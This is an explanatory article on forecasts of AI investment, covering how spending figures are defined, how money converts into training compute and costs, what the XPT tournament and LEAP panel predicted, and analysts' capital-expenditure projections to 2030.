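# Expert forecasts of AI investment and their use in compute and timeline models

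## What is being forecast, and how does money become compute?

Forecasts of AI investment are predictions of how much money companies, investors and governments will put into artificial intelligence over some period, from the coming quarter to the rest of the century. Stock analysts, market-research firms, participants in forecasting tournaments and researchers who model the long-run course of the technology all make them. The forecasts matter outside finance because compute costs money. To train a model, a developer runs an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips, and over the past decade more of this computation ("compute" for short) has generally produced better models. Anyone who wants to estimate when AI will reach some level of capability therefore tends to need a view on how fast spending will grow, and many published estimates of AI timelines include a spending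 forecast.

People use "AI investment" to mean at least six different quantities. The largest is several hundred times the smallest, they grow at different rates, and a good forecast of one may be nearly useless as a forecast of another.

### What the phrase "AI investment" covers

Private AI investment is equity money going into privately held AI companies. The usual series comes from Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly compendium of AI statistics, which uses data from the firm Quid and covers companies that have raised more than $1.5 million since 2013. The total was $344.7 billion in 2025, up from $151.5 billion in 2024. The previous edition gave a 2024 total of about $130 billion, so a forecast from 2025 may start from that lower base. The series is volatile, falling from $145.4 billion in 2021 to $104.3 billion by 2023, and a few very large deals now drive it. One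 $40 billion funding round by OpenAI equals more than a tenth of the 2025 total.

Corporate AI investment is a wider measure from the same database. It adds mergers and acquisitions, public share offerings and minority stakes, which Our World in Data, a statistics website, defines as holdings of less than half of a company's shares. This total reached $581.7 billion in 2025, but it is hard to use for estimating compute because $214.4 billion of it was mergers and acquisitions. When one company buys another, the money goes to the previous shareholders and need not fund any chip purchases.

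Most of the money for data centres is in neither total. It is counted as capital expenditure (capex), which is what a company spends in a year on long-lived assets. The largest spenders are the hyperscalers, the companies that run very large data centres. According to *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release*, by the research institute Epoch AI, which tracks trends in AI, the combined capex of Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle was nearly half a trillion dollars in 2025 and had grown by about 70% a year since early 2023. According to the IEA's *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly*, the capex of five technology companies now exceeds worldwide investment in oil and natural gas production.

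Spending in 2026 has been higher again. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, counts over $210 billion for Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Microsoft in the third quarter alone and over $515 billion for the first nine months, with company guidance of $720–740 billion for the full year. A *Financial Times* count, reported in Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, puts the same quarter at $207 billion. Nearly all of the difference comes from Amazon, whose spending is $78.7 billion with finance leases (long rentals that accountants treat as purchases) and $75.8 billion in the lower count. If a forecasting question depends on whether spending passes a threshold, the forecaster has to know whether finance leases are included.

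Capex also includes spending unrelated to AI. Of Amazon's $78.7 billion, $51.1 billion went to its cloud business and the rest to its other businesses, which include shops and warehouses. Technical infrastructure spending also covers more than chips. Alphabet told investors that about 65% of its technical infrastructure spending in the quarter went on servers and networking equipment, which it expects to use for six years, and 35% on data centres, which last between seven and forty years.

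Total data-centre spending also includes everyone else who builds or equips data centres, and research firms define it differently. Gartner (2026) estimates that the world spent $496 billion in 2025 on "data center systems", a category that includes equipment but not buildings. IDC's *AI Infrastructure Spending Caps Historic Year at ~$90 Billion in Q4 2025* (2026) counts only AI infrastructure and puts the year's total at $318 billion. Dell'Oro Group counts both facilities and equipment, and forecasts more than $1 trillion for 2026. Headlines about trillions by 2030 usually refer to a broad measure of this kind.

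A developer's compute budget is what a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic pays in a year for computing capacity, most of which it rents. OpenAI paid roughly $7 billion in 2024, according to estimates by Epoch AI, and about $16 billion in 2025. It has committed to about $50 billion for 2026, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). The cost of a training run is the cost of the computation that produced a particular model. This was probably around $0.4 billion for GPT-4.5, which OpenAI trained in 2024.

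| Quantity (billions of dollars) | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corporate AI investment | 253 | 582 | – | Stanford HAI |
| Private AI investment | 151 | 345 | – | Stanford HAI |
| Hyperscaler capex | about 250 (four companies) | nearly 500 (five companies) | over 515 in nine months (four companies) | Fitzgerald; Epoch AI |
| Data-centre equipment, worldwide | about 333 | 496 | – | Gartner |
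| OpenAI's compute bill | about 7 | about 16 | about 50 committed | Epoch AI; Epoch AI |
| Final training run of GPT-4.5 | about 0.4 | – | – | Epoch AI |

In 2024, then, corporate AI investment was more than 600 times the cost of the GPT-4.5 run. The rows cannot be added together, because the same dollar can appear in several of them. An investor buys shares in OpenAI, which counts as private investment. OpenAI uses the money to rent capacity from a cloud company, which counts as part of its compute budget. Once it has that contract, the cloud company builds a data centre and fills it with servers, and the spending appears in its capex and in Gartner's equipment total. The spending does not always happen in this order. A data centre has to exist before anyone can rent it, so capex in one year often supports compute bills in later years.

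### From dollars to operations

Nearly every model in this field rests on one piece of accounting. Researchers measure training compute in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on real numbers, and

*training compute = spending on the run × FLOP per dollar.*

Better algorithms let a developer reach the same performance with fewer operations. To capture this, modellers define

*effective compute = training compute × algorithmic gain,*

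where the gain is relative to the algorithms of some base year. If today's methods need a third of the operations that the base-year methods needed for the same result, the algorithmic gain is 3.

FLOP per dollar can sound like a property of the chip, but it depends on three things. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, convert operations into dollars with a formula that one can turn round to read

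*FLOP per dollar = (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) ÷ price per chip-hour.*

Utilisation is the fraction of the chip's theoretical peak that a training run achieves. They assume 15% to 35% for the main phase of training. The chip in their calculation, an Nvidia H800, peaks at 9.89 × 10<sup>14</sup> operations per second. At 25% utilisation and $2 an hour, a dollar buys about 4.5 × 10<sup>17</sup> FLOP and $100 million buys about 4.5 × 10<sup>25</sup>, near the top of Epoch AI's range for GPT-4o.

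The price of compute can rise as well as fall. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) reports that the hourly price of AI chips rose about 30% during 2026, as demand outran supply. With the same chip and utilisation, a 30% higher price means 23% fewer operations per dollar. Long-range models usually assume that FLOP per dollar climbs smoothly, which may be a fair approximation over a decade but can be wrong over a single year.

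Training compute is spending multiplied by FLOP per dollar, so its annual growth factor is the product of theirs. If spending on the largest run grows by a factor of 2.4 a year and FLOP per dollar by 1.4, training compute grows by a factor of 2.4 × 1.4 ≈ 3.4 a year. Over five years, spending rises about 80-fold, FLOP per dollar about 5-fold, and compute more than 400-fold. Most of the growth in this example comes from spending, which is why the spending assumption matters so much in what follows.

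Modellers often work in orders of magnitude, or factors of ten, so that they can add instead of multiply. A growth factor *g* equals log<sub>10</sub>(*g*) orders of magnitude. In the example, spending grows by 0.38 orders of magnitude a year and FLOP per dollar by 0.15, so compute grows by 0.53 and takes a little under two years to rise tenfold. The same rate can be expressed as a doubling time, which is log(2)/log(*g*) years for a yearly growth factor *g*. This is about nine and a half months for spending and seven months for compute.

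The same arithmetic works more loosely for the industry as a whole. In its 2026 essay, Epoch AI combines capex growth of 70% a year with chips that become about 30% more cost-effective each year. The product is 1.7 × 1.3 ≈ 2.2, yet newly installed compute in 2025 was about 2.7 times that of 2024. Either a rising share of capex going to AI chips or an unusually good generation of hardware would explain the difference. Capex is a yearly flow that adds to the stock of installed compute, so even flat spending would keep increasing the world's computing capacity for some years.

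### Estimating the cost of a training run

Developers seldom publish what a training run cost, so outsiders have to estimate it. A simple method is to multiply the number of chip-hours by the market price of renting a chip in the cloud for an hour. It needs little data, but it tends to overstate the cost for a company that owns its chips or has negotiated a private rate.

The alternative is to ask how much value the hardware lost while the run was using it. Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024), in *The Rising Costs of Training Frontier AI Models*, begin with the purchase price of the chips and servers and add about 23% for the network that connects the servers. They then assume that hardware loses value at the rate at which newer chips improve, 0.14 orders of magnitude a year, so that a chip one year old is worth about 72% of its original price. The charge for a run is

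*value per chip at the start × (chip-hours ÷ 8,760) × 0.32,*

where 8,760 is the number of hours in a year and 0.32 is the depreciation rate in the form that the formula requires. Electricity comes on top. A run that occupies a cluster for 100 days would bear about 9% of the cluster's value. This is why two very different prices for GPT-4 are both correct: Cottier and colleagues estimate that the hardware cost $800 million to acquire, while the amortised cost of the run, energy included, was $40 million. The larger number tells a newcomer how much capital it must find. The smaller one is nearer to what the run used up.

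Cottier and colleagues' main finding is that amortised cost grew by a factor of 2.4 a year (90% confidence interval 2.0 to 2.9) among 41 models that ranked in the top ten for training compute when they came out, between late 2015 and the end of 2023. Estimates based on cloud prices were about twice as high on average but grew at almost the same rate, 2.5 times a year. The two methods therefore agree much better on the trend than on the cost of any individual model. The result is somewhat sensitive to the inclusion of models that used Google's in-house chips, which have no public price. Without those models, growth is about 3 times a year. Extending the central trend, they expected the first publicly announced billion-dollar training run by the start of 2027.

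The trend covers computation only. In estimates for four models, the cost of research staff, including shares and options, made up 29% to 49% of the total development cost.

GPT-4.5 gives a rough check on whether growth of 2.4 times a year is still a reasonable figure. Epoch AI estimates that its training used 40,000 to 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, at a rental price of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour. The geometric midpoints of these ranges give a cost of about $390 million. If GPT-4 would have cost about $80 million at cloud prices, twice its amortised cost, then the cost of OpenAI's largest training run grew about fivefold in the two years between the models' releases, or a bit over twofold a year. This is close to the old trend, though the inputs are uncertain enough to be consistent with quite different growth rates. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute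 than GPT-4.5, whereas earlier whole-number generations of GPT had each used around 100 times more than the one before.

Epoch AI estimates that compute in the largest runs grows four to five times a year, based on data that thin out after early 2025. But multiplying yearly spending growth of 2.4 times by hardware growth of 1.4 times gives only 3.4. Part of the gap may come from number formats. Cottier and colleagues measured hardware progress at a fixed 32-bit precision, and they note that the one-time gains from switching to shorter, less precise numbers would make the rate faster. The studies also use different sets of models. Multiplying published growth rates from separate sources will not necessarily reproduce a direct measurement exactly.

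### How a developer divides its compute

Developers use compute for three main purposes: the final training runs that produce released models, the research and experiments that precede those runs, and inference, which means running finished models for users. OpenAI's spending in 2024 is the best-documented case. Epoch AI estimates that the company spent $5 billion on research and development compute and $1.8 billion on inference. Denain and Wu estimate that final training runs accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion. The rest went to smaller trial runs, synthetic data, basic research and models that OpenAI never released.

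These numbers are less certain than they look because they come from documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over, and include a guess that the company was spreading its research costs over two years. Denain and Wu therefore looked for other cases and found two in the stock-market filings of Chinese developers. Final runs took 22.6% of research compute spending at MiniMax and 12.3% at Z.ai. One video model accounts for much of the MiniMax figure, and without that model family the share drops to about 12%. The sample is only three companies and the estimates have wide error bars, but the companies differ in size, country and business, and final runs are a clear minority of research compute spending at each.

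This overhead is larger than researchers assumed not long ago. In 2024 Cottier and colleagues assumed that developing a model took between 1.2 and 4 times the compute of its final run, in total. OpenAI's share implies a ratio of about ten. The two ratios are not quite comparable, because OpenAI's is in dollars and covers the whole company's research, and experiments use chips less efficiently than a final run does. Still, multiplying the cost of a model's final run by two or three will probably underestimate the cost of developing it.

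The split between research and inference also changes. OpenAI used nearly three quarters of its compute for research in 2024, but divided it about evenly between the two in 2025.

The size of the largest training run depends on how the compute bought with AI investment is divided among developers and uses. By Epoch AI's count, the five largest hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, but that figure doesn't show who was using it. OpenAI was using perhaps 10% to 15% of the compute then in operation, and the five best-equipped developers together probably used less than half. If half of OpenAI's share goes to research, and a tenth of that to final training runs, those runs use roughly 0.6% of the world total. Each of these fractions can change independently. OpenAI's compute has been quadrupling each year while the world's has tripled, so its share has been growing.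 The company could also put far more of its research compute into a single run without raising more money, or use all of its new capacity to serve customers.

In 2025, private AI investment and OpenAI's compute bill both more than doubled, but the company's flagship model that year took less training compute than the one before it. Total investment limits how large a training run can be, and the two will probably rise together over many years. From one year to the next, though, a forecaster can infer rather little about the size of a training run from total investment alone.

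### Reading a forecast

Careful forecasters give a range of values with probabilities attached. A forecaster's median is the value she thinks the outcome is equally likely to exceed or fall below. She gives the outcome a 10% chance of exceeding her 90th percentile, and if she judges her own uncertainty well, the range from her 10th to her 90th percentile should contain the truth four times in five. The median forecast reported by a survey is usually the middle value of the individual medians, so it doesn't show how unsure each person was. Unlike a forecaster's range, the 90% interval that Cottier and colleagues attach to their growth rate describes how precisely the past data estimate a past trend, and it makes no allowance for the trend changing.

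Multiplying the low ends of several ranges, and then the high ends, usually gives too wide a range for the product, because the inputs are unlikely to all be low, or all be high, at once. Epoch AI's ranges for GPT-4.5 run from the 10th to the 90th percentile. Multiplying the three low values for chips, days and price gives a cost of $130 million for the run, and multiplying the three high values gives $1.2 billion. If the inputs are independent and their logarithms follow a bell curve, the 10th and 90th percentiles of the cost are about $205 million and $750 million. Denain and Wu handle this problem by drawing 50,000 random combinations of the inputs and calculating the percentiles from the results.

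A timeline model multiplies spending, FLOP per dollar and algorithmic gain together. If a scenario sets each input at its 90th percentile and the three are independent, the chance that all three will match or exceed those values is about one in a thousand. Independence is a strong assumption, though, because rapid progress in hardware or algorithms could easily attract more spending. When the inputs rise and fall together, extreme outcomes become more likely.

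## What have expert tournaments and panels predicted?

Most panel forecasts of AI spending come from two projects run by the Forecasting Research Institute. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) of 2022, forecasters predicted the cost of the single most expensive AI experiment, up to 2050. In the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which began in 2025, they predicted how much private money AI companies would raise, up to 2030. In 2024 the amount raised was several hundred times the cost of the most expensive experiment, so readers can infer little about one set of forecasts from the other. In both projects, though, the typical forecaster expected spending to grow much more slowly than in the preceding years.

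### The 2022 tournament

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 with 169 participants. Some were superforecasters, people whose forecasts in earlier geopolitical tournaments had been among the most accurate, and the others were experts on subjects related to existential risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* counts 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but Williams, in another post written with the institute, reverses the numbers. The results below are medians within each group, so the discrepancy hardly affects them.

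Participants deliberated in four stages, with incentives both to forecast accurately and to write arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The second incentive works against forecasters' usual reason to keep useful information to themselves in a tournament. Teams also summarised their disagreements in writing, so readers can see why people gave the numbers they did. Forecasting stopped on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

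Hadshar, who analysed the AI questions with the institute, notes that about two thirds of the experts who answered them specialised in AI or in existential risk generally, and the rest came from other fields. Too few AI specialists took part for their answers to be worth reporting separately, so the expert figures do not represent the views of people who build AI systems.

Question 46 asked how much would be spent on compute for the largest AI experiment by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050, so it concerned the cost of a single training run. Questions 47 and 48 covered the other two factors in the previous section's accounting, the price of computation and algorithmic efficiency. For 2024, the median superforecaster expected the largest experiment to cost $35 million and the median expert $60 million. Both forecasts were low. GPT-4, which OpenAI released less than five months after the tournament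 closed, cost about $40 million on Cottier and colleagues' amortised measure and roughly twice that at cloud prices.

The forecasts for 2050 matter more to anyone modelling the long run. Hadshar summarises them as yearly growth rates, which follow from

*yearly growth = (forecast for 2050 ÷ forecast for 2024)<sup>1/26</sup> − 1.*

Each participant had given a 5th, 25th, 50th, 75th and 95th percentile for each date. Hadshar took the group's median 5th percentile at both dates and worked out the growth between them, then did the same with the median 95th percentile.

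| Group | Median for 2024 | Yearly growth to 2050, low and high | Total growth over 26 years | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters | $35 million | 6.4% and 11% | 5-fold and 15-fold | 11 and 7 years |
| Experts | $60 million | 5.7% and 19.5% | 4-fold and 100-fold | 13 and 4 years |

Cottier and colleagues measured growth of 2.4 times a year. At that rate, a fifteenfold increase takes about three years and a hundredfold increase takes a little over five. The superforecasters' high figure therefore amounts to about as much growth over 25 years as developers had been producing every three years.

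These growth ranges are narrower than the forecasters' uncertainty. The high figure is the growth rate from a high value in 2024 to a high value in 2050, but spending could start in the middle of the range and finish at the top. The superforecasters' median 95th percentile for 2024 was $70 million, which would grow to roughly $1 billion by 2050 at 11% a year. Reaching $1 billion from their central estimate of $35 million would take growth of about 14% a year. That is still much slower than the measured trend, which pointed to a billion-dollar run by the start of 2027.

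### Why the tournament's forecasters expected slow growth

According to one team's summary, forecasters split mainly between two approaches. Some started from the cost of current projects and applied a modest multiplier. Others followed Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at Open Philanthropy who had published a model of AI timelines in 2020, and expected rapid scaling to continue until it reached a large economic limit. The limits they considered were the value that AI had demonstrably added, the budgets of technology companies, and the share of GDP that countries have devoted to megaprojects. The team's median came from the first approach.

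Several arguments for low forecasts relied on recent costs. One team thought training costs had stayed at around $10 million for some years, because AlphaZero, a game-playing system from 2017, and PaLM, a Google language model from 2022, seemed to have cost similar amounts. Another team compared actual spending with an older, much steeper trend, on which the largest experiment of 2021 would have cost between $0.2 billion and $1.5 billion, whereas GPT-3 had cost $4.6 million. The team added that the trend would have reached $200 billion by 2023 or 2024, more than even the largest companies could pay.

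This was good evidence against the steep trend. It was weaker evidence that growth had stopped, because spending could grow much more slowly than a rate that would bankrupt Google within a few years and still grow much faster than 10% a year. The comparison of AlphaZero with PaLM also rests on two projects that had different purposes and whose costs outsiders had to estimate. Forecasters can only see published models, and OpenAI had not yet announced GPT-4 when the tournament closed, so the largest project they could use as a starting point was probably out of date.

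Many participants expected cheaper computation to hold spending down, as chips improved, algorithms needed fewer operations, and developers built on existing models. One team expected these savings to offset growth in model size after 2030, so that costs would level off or even fall. But falling prices would reduce spending only if developers ran out of profitable uses for extra compute. If the price of an operation halves and developers respond by using three times as many operations, their bill rises by 50%. Something similar happened between 2015 and 2023, when spending on the largest training runs more than doubled each year even as hardware became steadily more cost-effective.

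A shortage of data was one reason to think that spending on training might be limited. In early 2022, the AI company DeepMind's Chinchilla study found that developers were making language models too large for the amount of text they trained them on. One team concluded that models with more than about 100 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) would not have enough text to train on properly, and that GPT-4 would probably not be much larger than the Chinchilla model. Another team made a similar argument but was unsure why the shortage should last, since developers could turn to other material such as video. The reasoning also has a gap, because training compute depends on both the number of parameters and the amount of data. A smaller model that reads more text can take as much compute to train as a bigger one that reads less, so data would limit spending only if it ran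 short in absolute terms.

The rationales also reflect the financial conditions of late 2022. Interest rates were rising, Meta and Google were cutting costs, and one team suggested that the days of "easy money" might be over. Some forecasters doubted that larger training runs would ever pay for themselves and wondered whether researchers had done the recent ones to show off. These may have been sensible reasons for caution about 2023 and 2024, but they matter much less for 2050, because the economy will have been through several more cycles by then.

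Some of the low forecasts reflected the wording of the question more than the economics of AI. One team wrote that developers might move to modular systems, so that total spending on training would "increase a good deal" while each experiment stayed small. Another forecaster doubted that "a single AI experiment" would mean anything by 2050, because developers might continually improve long-lived models instead of training new ones from scratch. A third possibility was that if nobody wants a run to last more than a few months, the physical size of data centres limits how much anyone can spend on it. All of this is compatible with enormous investment in AI, so reading the answers to question 46 as predictions about the whole industry would make some of these forecasters seem more pessimistic than they were.

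The case for higher spending had three main parts. Wealthy companies were competing to develop and sell AI, and had strong incentives to continue. Companies had only begun to earn money from the technology, so spending could rise as its value became clearer. And one or more governments might launch a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, the Large Hadron Collider or the ITER fusion reactor, perhaps because of rivalry between the United States and China. However, the team that made the second argument still had a median forecast of only $25 million for 2024, which is less than GPT-4 cost.

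One forecaster gave astronomical figures for later years, reasoning that AI might cause an economic explosion and provide almost unlimited resources for further experiments. Such an answer has little effect on a group median. If one participant in a hundred raised her prediction from $1 billion to $100 trillion, the median would change little or not at all. This protects the result from careless answers, but it also leaves out almost all information about an outcome that a small minority takes seriously. That information matters for models in which the fastest scenarios determine how early transformative AI could arrive.

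### What the 2025 panel expected of private investment

In LEAP, unlike the tournament, the institute surveys the same people every month, and plans to do so for three years, to see how their views change and who turns out to be right. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the panel and its first three survey waves. The panel had 339 experts: 119 who worked on AI policy, 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry and 68 economists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, 20 of those in industry worked for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta or Nvidia. The institute also surveyed 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the American public.

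In the third wave, the panel forecast global private investment in AI in 2027 and 2030, given a 2024 baseline of $130 billion. The actual figures will be taken from Our World in Data's series, which excludes most spending on data centres.

Our World in Data reports the series in constant 2021 dollars, whereas Stanford's 2024 total of $151.5 billion is in 2024 dollars. American prices rose by about 16% between 2021 and 2024, which explains nearly all of the difference between the two figures. The question said only "billion USD", and a panellist who thought in current dollars would have needed to lower her forecast to allow for inflation up to 2030. With inflation of even 2.5% a year after 2024, prices in 2030 would be about a third higher than in 2021.

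| Private AI investment (billions of dollars) | Median forecast | Middle half of individual medians | Typical person's own 25th to 75th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts, 2027 | 200 | 169–268 | 150–260 |
| Experts, 2030 | 260 | 196–400 | 175–400 |
| Public, 2027 | 160 | 138–210 | 139–183 |
| Public, 2030 | 183 | 150–300 | 155–220 |

Superforecasters gave answers close to those of the experts. A tenth of the experts put their medians for 2030 above $750 billion.

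The median expert's forecasts imply growth of about 15% a year from 2024 to 2027, and then about 9% a year to 2030. Panellists who favoured extrapolation pointed out that the series had grown by more than 30% a year on average from 2013 to 2024. Growth of 34% a year would take investment from $130 billion to $750 billion by 2030, so the 90th-percentile forecast, though far above the median, implied little more than a continuation of the past decade's average growth. Investment has since grown faster than that. Even after adjustment for inflation, the total for 2025 is above what the median expert expected for 2030.

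The table's second-to-last column gives the middle half of individual medians, which shows how much people disagreed with each other. The last column shows how unsure a typical person was about their own answer. For the experts' 2030 forecasts, the two ranges are almost identical. Similarly, across the survey as a whole, Murphy and colleagues attribute about half of the total variation in expert forecasts to disagreement between people and half to each person's own uncertainty.

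Members of the public gave narrower ranges than the experts. For 2030, the typical respondent's range was only $65 billion wide, but the middle half of the public's central estimates spanned $150 billion. When people disagree by much more than their own ranges allow, many of them must be overconfident. The experts' wider ranges were more reasonable in this respect, although a wide range can still miss the actual figure if it is centered on too low a number.

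### How one data series gave $355 billion and $997 billion

One panellist made two forecasts from the same data. Investment would reach $242 billion in 2027 and $355 billion in 2030 if it grew linearly, or $360 billion and $997 billion in those years if it grew exponentially. The panellist did not give the intermediate steps in the rationale, but they are fairly easy to reconstruct from the results.

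The straight line rises by $113 billion in three years, which is $37.7 billion a year. Going back three years from 2027 gives $129 billion, so the line starts at the 2024 total. The exponential curve grows by a factor of 997 ÷ 360 = 2.77 in three years, or 1.404 a year, and going back three years from 2027 gives $130 billion. Another panellist mentions a total of $93 billion for 2023. From 2023 to 2024, then, investment rose by about $37 billion, or about 40%. The two methods are

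*linear: 130 + 37.7 × 6 ≈ 355*

*exponential: 130 × 1.404<sup>6</sup> ≈ 997*

with a small difference from rounding in the first. Both appear to take the change in one year and repeat it six times. The linear method repeats the number of dollars, and the exponential method repeats the percentage. After one year the two forecasts differ by only about $15 billion, but after six years one is nearly three times the other.

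2024 was also an unusual year to repeat, because investment was recovering from a slump. In 2021 dollars, investment was about $145 billion in 2021, higher than in 2024. The trend from 2021 to 2024 was therefore a slow decline, and extending it with either a line or a curve would have given about $100 billion for 2030. The choice of starting year changes the answer even more than the choice between a line and a curve. Since extrapolating a trend leaves this much freedom, it isn't surprising that panellists who used the same data made very different forecasts.

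The median expert forecast $260 billion, which is below even the linear forecast. Most of the panel must have expected the 2024 rebound to fade, or seen a substantial chance that investment would fall.

### The panel's reasons

Panellists with high forecasts thought the 2024 recovery was significant because it had happened while interest rates were high. One of them argued that $1 trillion is not much compared with the world's investable assets. This suggests that such a sum is possible, but not that investors will want to put so much into AI. Others emphasised how little companies had done so far. One cited a McKinsey survey in which 92% of companies planned to increase their AI spending over three years, but only 1% of leaders called their company mature in its use of AI. Another panellist started from a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast, which had overestimated the 2023 total by $17 billion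 but came within $2 billion of the 2024 total. Working from its projection of $158 billion for 2025, the panellist forecast $250–300 billion for 2027 and $500–600 billion for 2030.

The opposing camp worried mostly about a bubble. They cited warnings from Deutsche Bank and the consultancy Bain, drew comparisons with the dot-com crash of 2000, and doubted that productivity gains would come quickly enough to justify what investors were paying. One wrote that companies like OpenAI were burning money on infrastructure without knowing what people would use it for.

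A more quantitative panellist looked at recessions. The United States has had 14 since the Great Depression began, or about one every seven years. If recessions arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of at least one in the next *t* years is

*1 − e<sup>−t/7</sup>.*

The panellist reported a 33% chance of a recession by 2027 and 61% by 2030. The formula gives about 53% for the period from autumn 2025 to the end of 2030, so the second figure seems somewhat high, but a forecast to 2030 should still allow for a downturn. The case that a recession would reduce AI investment is much weaker. Private AI investment fell by more than a quarter between 2021 and 2023 without a US recession, and a future recession might not reduce it if investors still believed in the technology.

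One panellist argued for a low forecast on the grounds that leading companies would mature, merge or find other sources of funds, and that statisticians would stop counting some of the work as "AI" once it had become an ordinary part of business software. The Our World in Data series excludes publicly traded companies, so if a large developer went public, the series would omit the money it raised from the share sale and anything it raised afterwards. Private investment could then fall sharply in a year when AI companies raised more than ever. Panellists arguing for a higher forecast noted that start-ups now stay private for longer because private money is so easy to get. A few very large deals make up much of the total, so the forecast for 2030 depends in part on when perhaps two or three companies go public.

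The panellists also disagreed about geography. One expected growth in China to lift investment across Asia, including India. Another pointed out that most of the money was going to American companies and saw no reason to think that the rest of the world would make up for a slowdown in the United States.

### Data centres and company values

The fourth wave, in November and December 2025, covered the physical infrastructure that AI spending buys. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports forecasts for the total capacity of hyperscale data centres, which the survey defined, following the IEA, as sites with a capacity of 100 megawatts. Their total capacity worldwide was 36 gigawatts in 2024. The median expert predicted 92 gigawatts for the end of 2030, the median superforecaster 86, and the median member of the public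 83.

The experts' forecast of growth from 36 to 92 gigawatts implies an increase of about 17% a year, compared with 12% a year for private investment over the same period. The two rates are compatible because capacity accumulates. Companies would have to add an average of about nine gigawatts a year, which they could do without any growth in spending. Power capacity doesn't measure how much computation the world will have, because each new generation of chips performs more operations with the same electricity. Some of the capacity is also used for ordinary cloud services rather than AI.

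All three groups gave similar forecasts on this question, near the middle of the IEA's range of 62 to 108 gigawatts for 2030. On private investment, the public's forecast had been 30% below the experts'. The closer agreement here seems more likely to come from forecasters starting with the IEA's official projection than from their knowing more about data centres, since no such projection existed for private investment. If so, the agreement adds little to the evidence that the IEA's range already provided.

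Experts in the same wave also forecast the value of leading AI companies per employee, which was $14.2 million in the third quarter of 2025. The median expert expected $20 million by the end of 2030 and $32 million by the end of 2040, which is growth of 5% to 7% a year. For 2026, the median expert gave a 25% chance of $13 million or less and a 25% chance of $21 million or more. The ratio is an imperfect guide to investment because it rises when a company lays people off as well as when investors bid up its shares. Panellists disagreed about why valuations were high. Some saw a bubble in both data-centre construction and share prices, while others thought AI agents would let companies increase their revenue enormously without hiring.

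Later waves turned to security, robotics, the wider economy, and the risks and benefits of AI, and none appears to have repeated the investment question. There is some reason to think the answers would be higher now. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel again rated how important a technology AI will be by 2040, a first-wave question answered on a ten-point scale. Among repeat participants, the average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters. The changes were small, and three quarters of participants stayed within a point of their earlier answer. But the forecasters had also seen private investment more than double in the meantime, which probably raised their spending forecasts.

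### Prediction platforms

Public forecasting websites have also asked about AI investment, usually over short periods and with few participants. In January 2023, Good Judgment Open's *Will total global corporate investment in AI in 2023 reach or exceed* (2023) asked whether the year's total would reach at least $300 billion on the AI Index's measure. That is the wide corporate measure, so one large takeover could have changed the answer. A question with one threshold also gives less information than the percentiles that LEAP and the tournament collected, because someone who gives a 5% chance of reaching $300 billion might expect $100 billion or $250 billion.

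Metaculus, a site where anyone can register and forecast, has run questions on several of the quantities in this field, including total annual investment in AI companies. Metaculus' *What will be the US : China ratio for private investment* had attracted 17 forecasters, too few for the result to be very informative as a crowd judgement. The Metaculus question closest to the tournament's question 46 asks what the most expensive training run will cost in a series of years. By mid-2025, the page for Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) listed an estimate of $734 million for one of those years, about 20 times the superforecasters' median for 2024. Most of the difference is probably because the Metaculus forecasters knew about GPT-4 and its successors, while the tournament's participants had stopped forecasting before any of them came out.

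### Forecasts beyond 2050

The tournament's spending question stops at 2050, and LEAP's investment question stops at 2030. No tournament or panel appears to have forecast AI investment after 2050, although both projects have asked forecasters about other developments as far ahead as 2100. The tournament included a question about explosive economic growth by that year, and LEAP's eighth wave asked for the probability that most of its panellists would agree, before 2100, that artificial general intelligence exists. Investment estimates that run to the end of the century come from models, whose builders choose a growth rate and usually a ceiling, such as a fixed share of world output.

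Even the forecasts for 2050 are a weak basis for calculation. They date from 2022, they concern single experiments, and some of the forecasters doubted that the question would still make sense by 2050. However, they are the only panel forecasts of AI spending that extend past 2030.

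## What do market analysts and companies project to 2030?

Banks and market-research firms forecast far larger sums than LEAP's panel did, mostly because they count capital expenditure, whereas LEAP's question covered only equity raised by private companies. Few of them forecast more than two years ahead. The forecasts that reach 2030 or 2031 range from $1.7 trillion to $7.6 trillion, but much of that spread arises because some cover a single year and others total several years.

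### Yearly levels and running totals

Dell'Oro Group (2026) expects worldwide data-centre capex to reach $1.7 trillion by 2030. This must be an annual figure, because the firm also expected spending to approach $1 trillion in 2026 alone. It covers all types of data centre, and the four largest US cloud companies account for about half of it.

JPMorgan's estimate, by contrast, is a cumulative total. In June, the bank raised its estimate of worldwide AI-related capex "through 2030" from $5.1 trillion to $5.5 trillion (Fortune, 2026). If the total starts in 2026, it averages $1.1 trillion a year.

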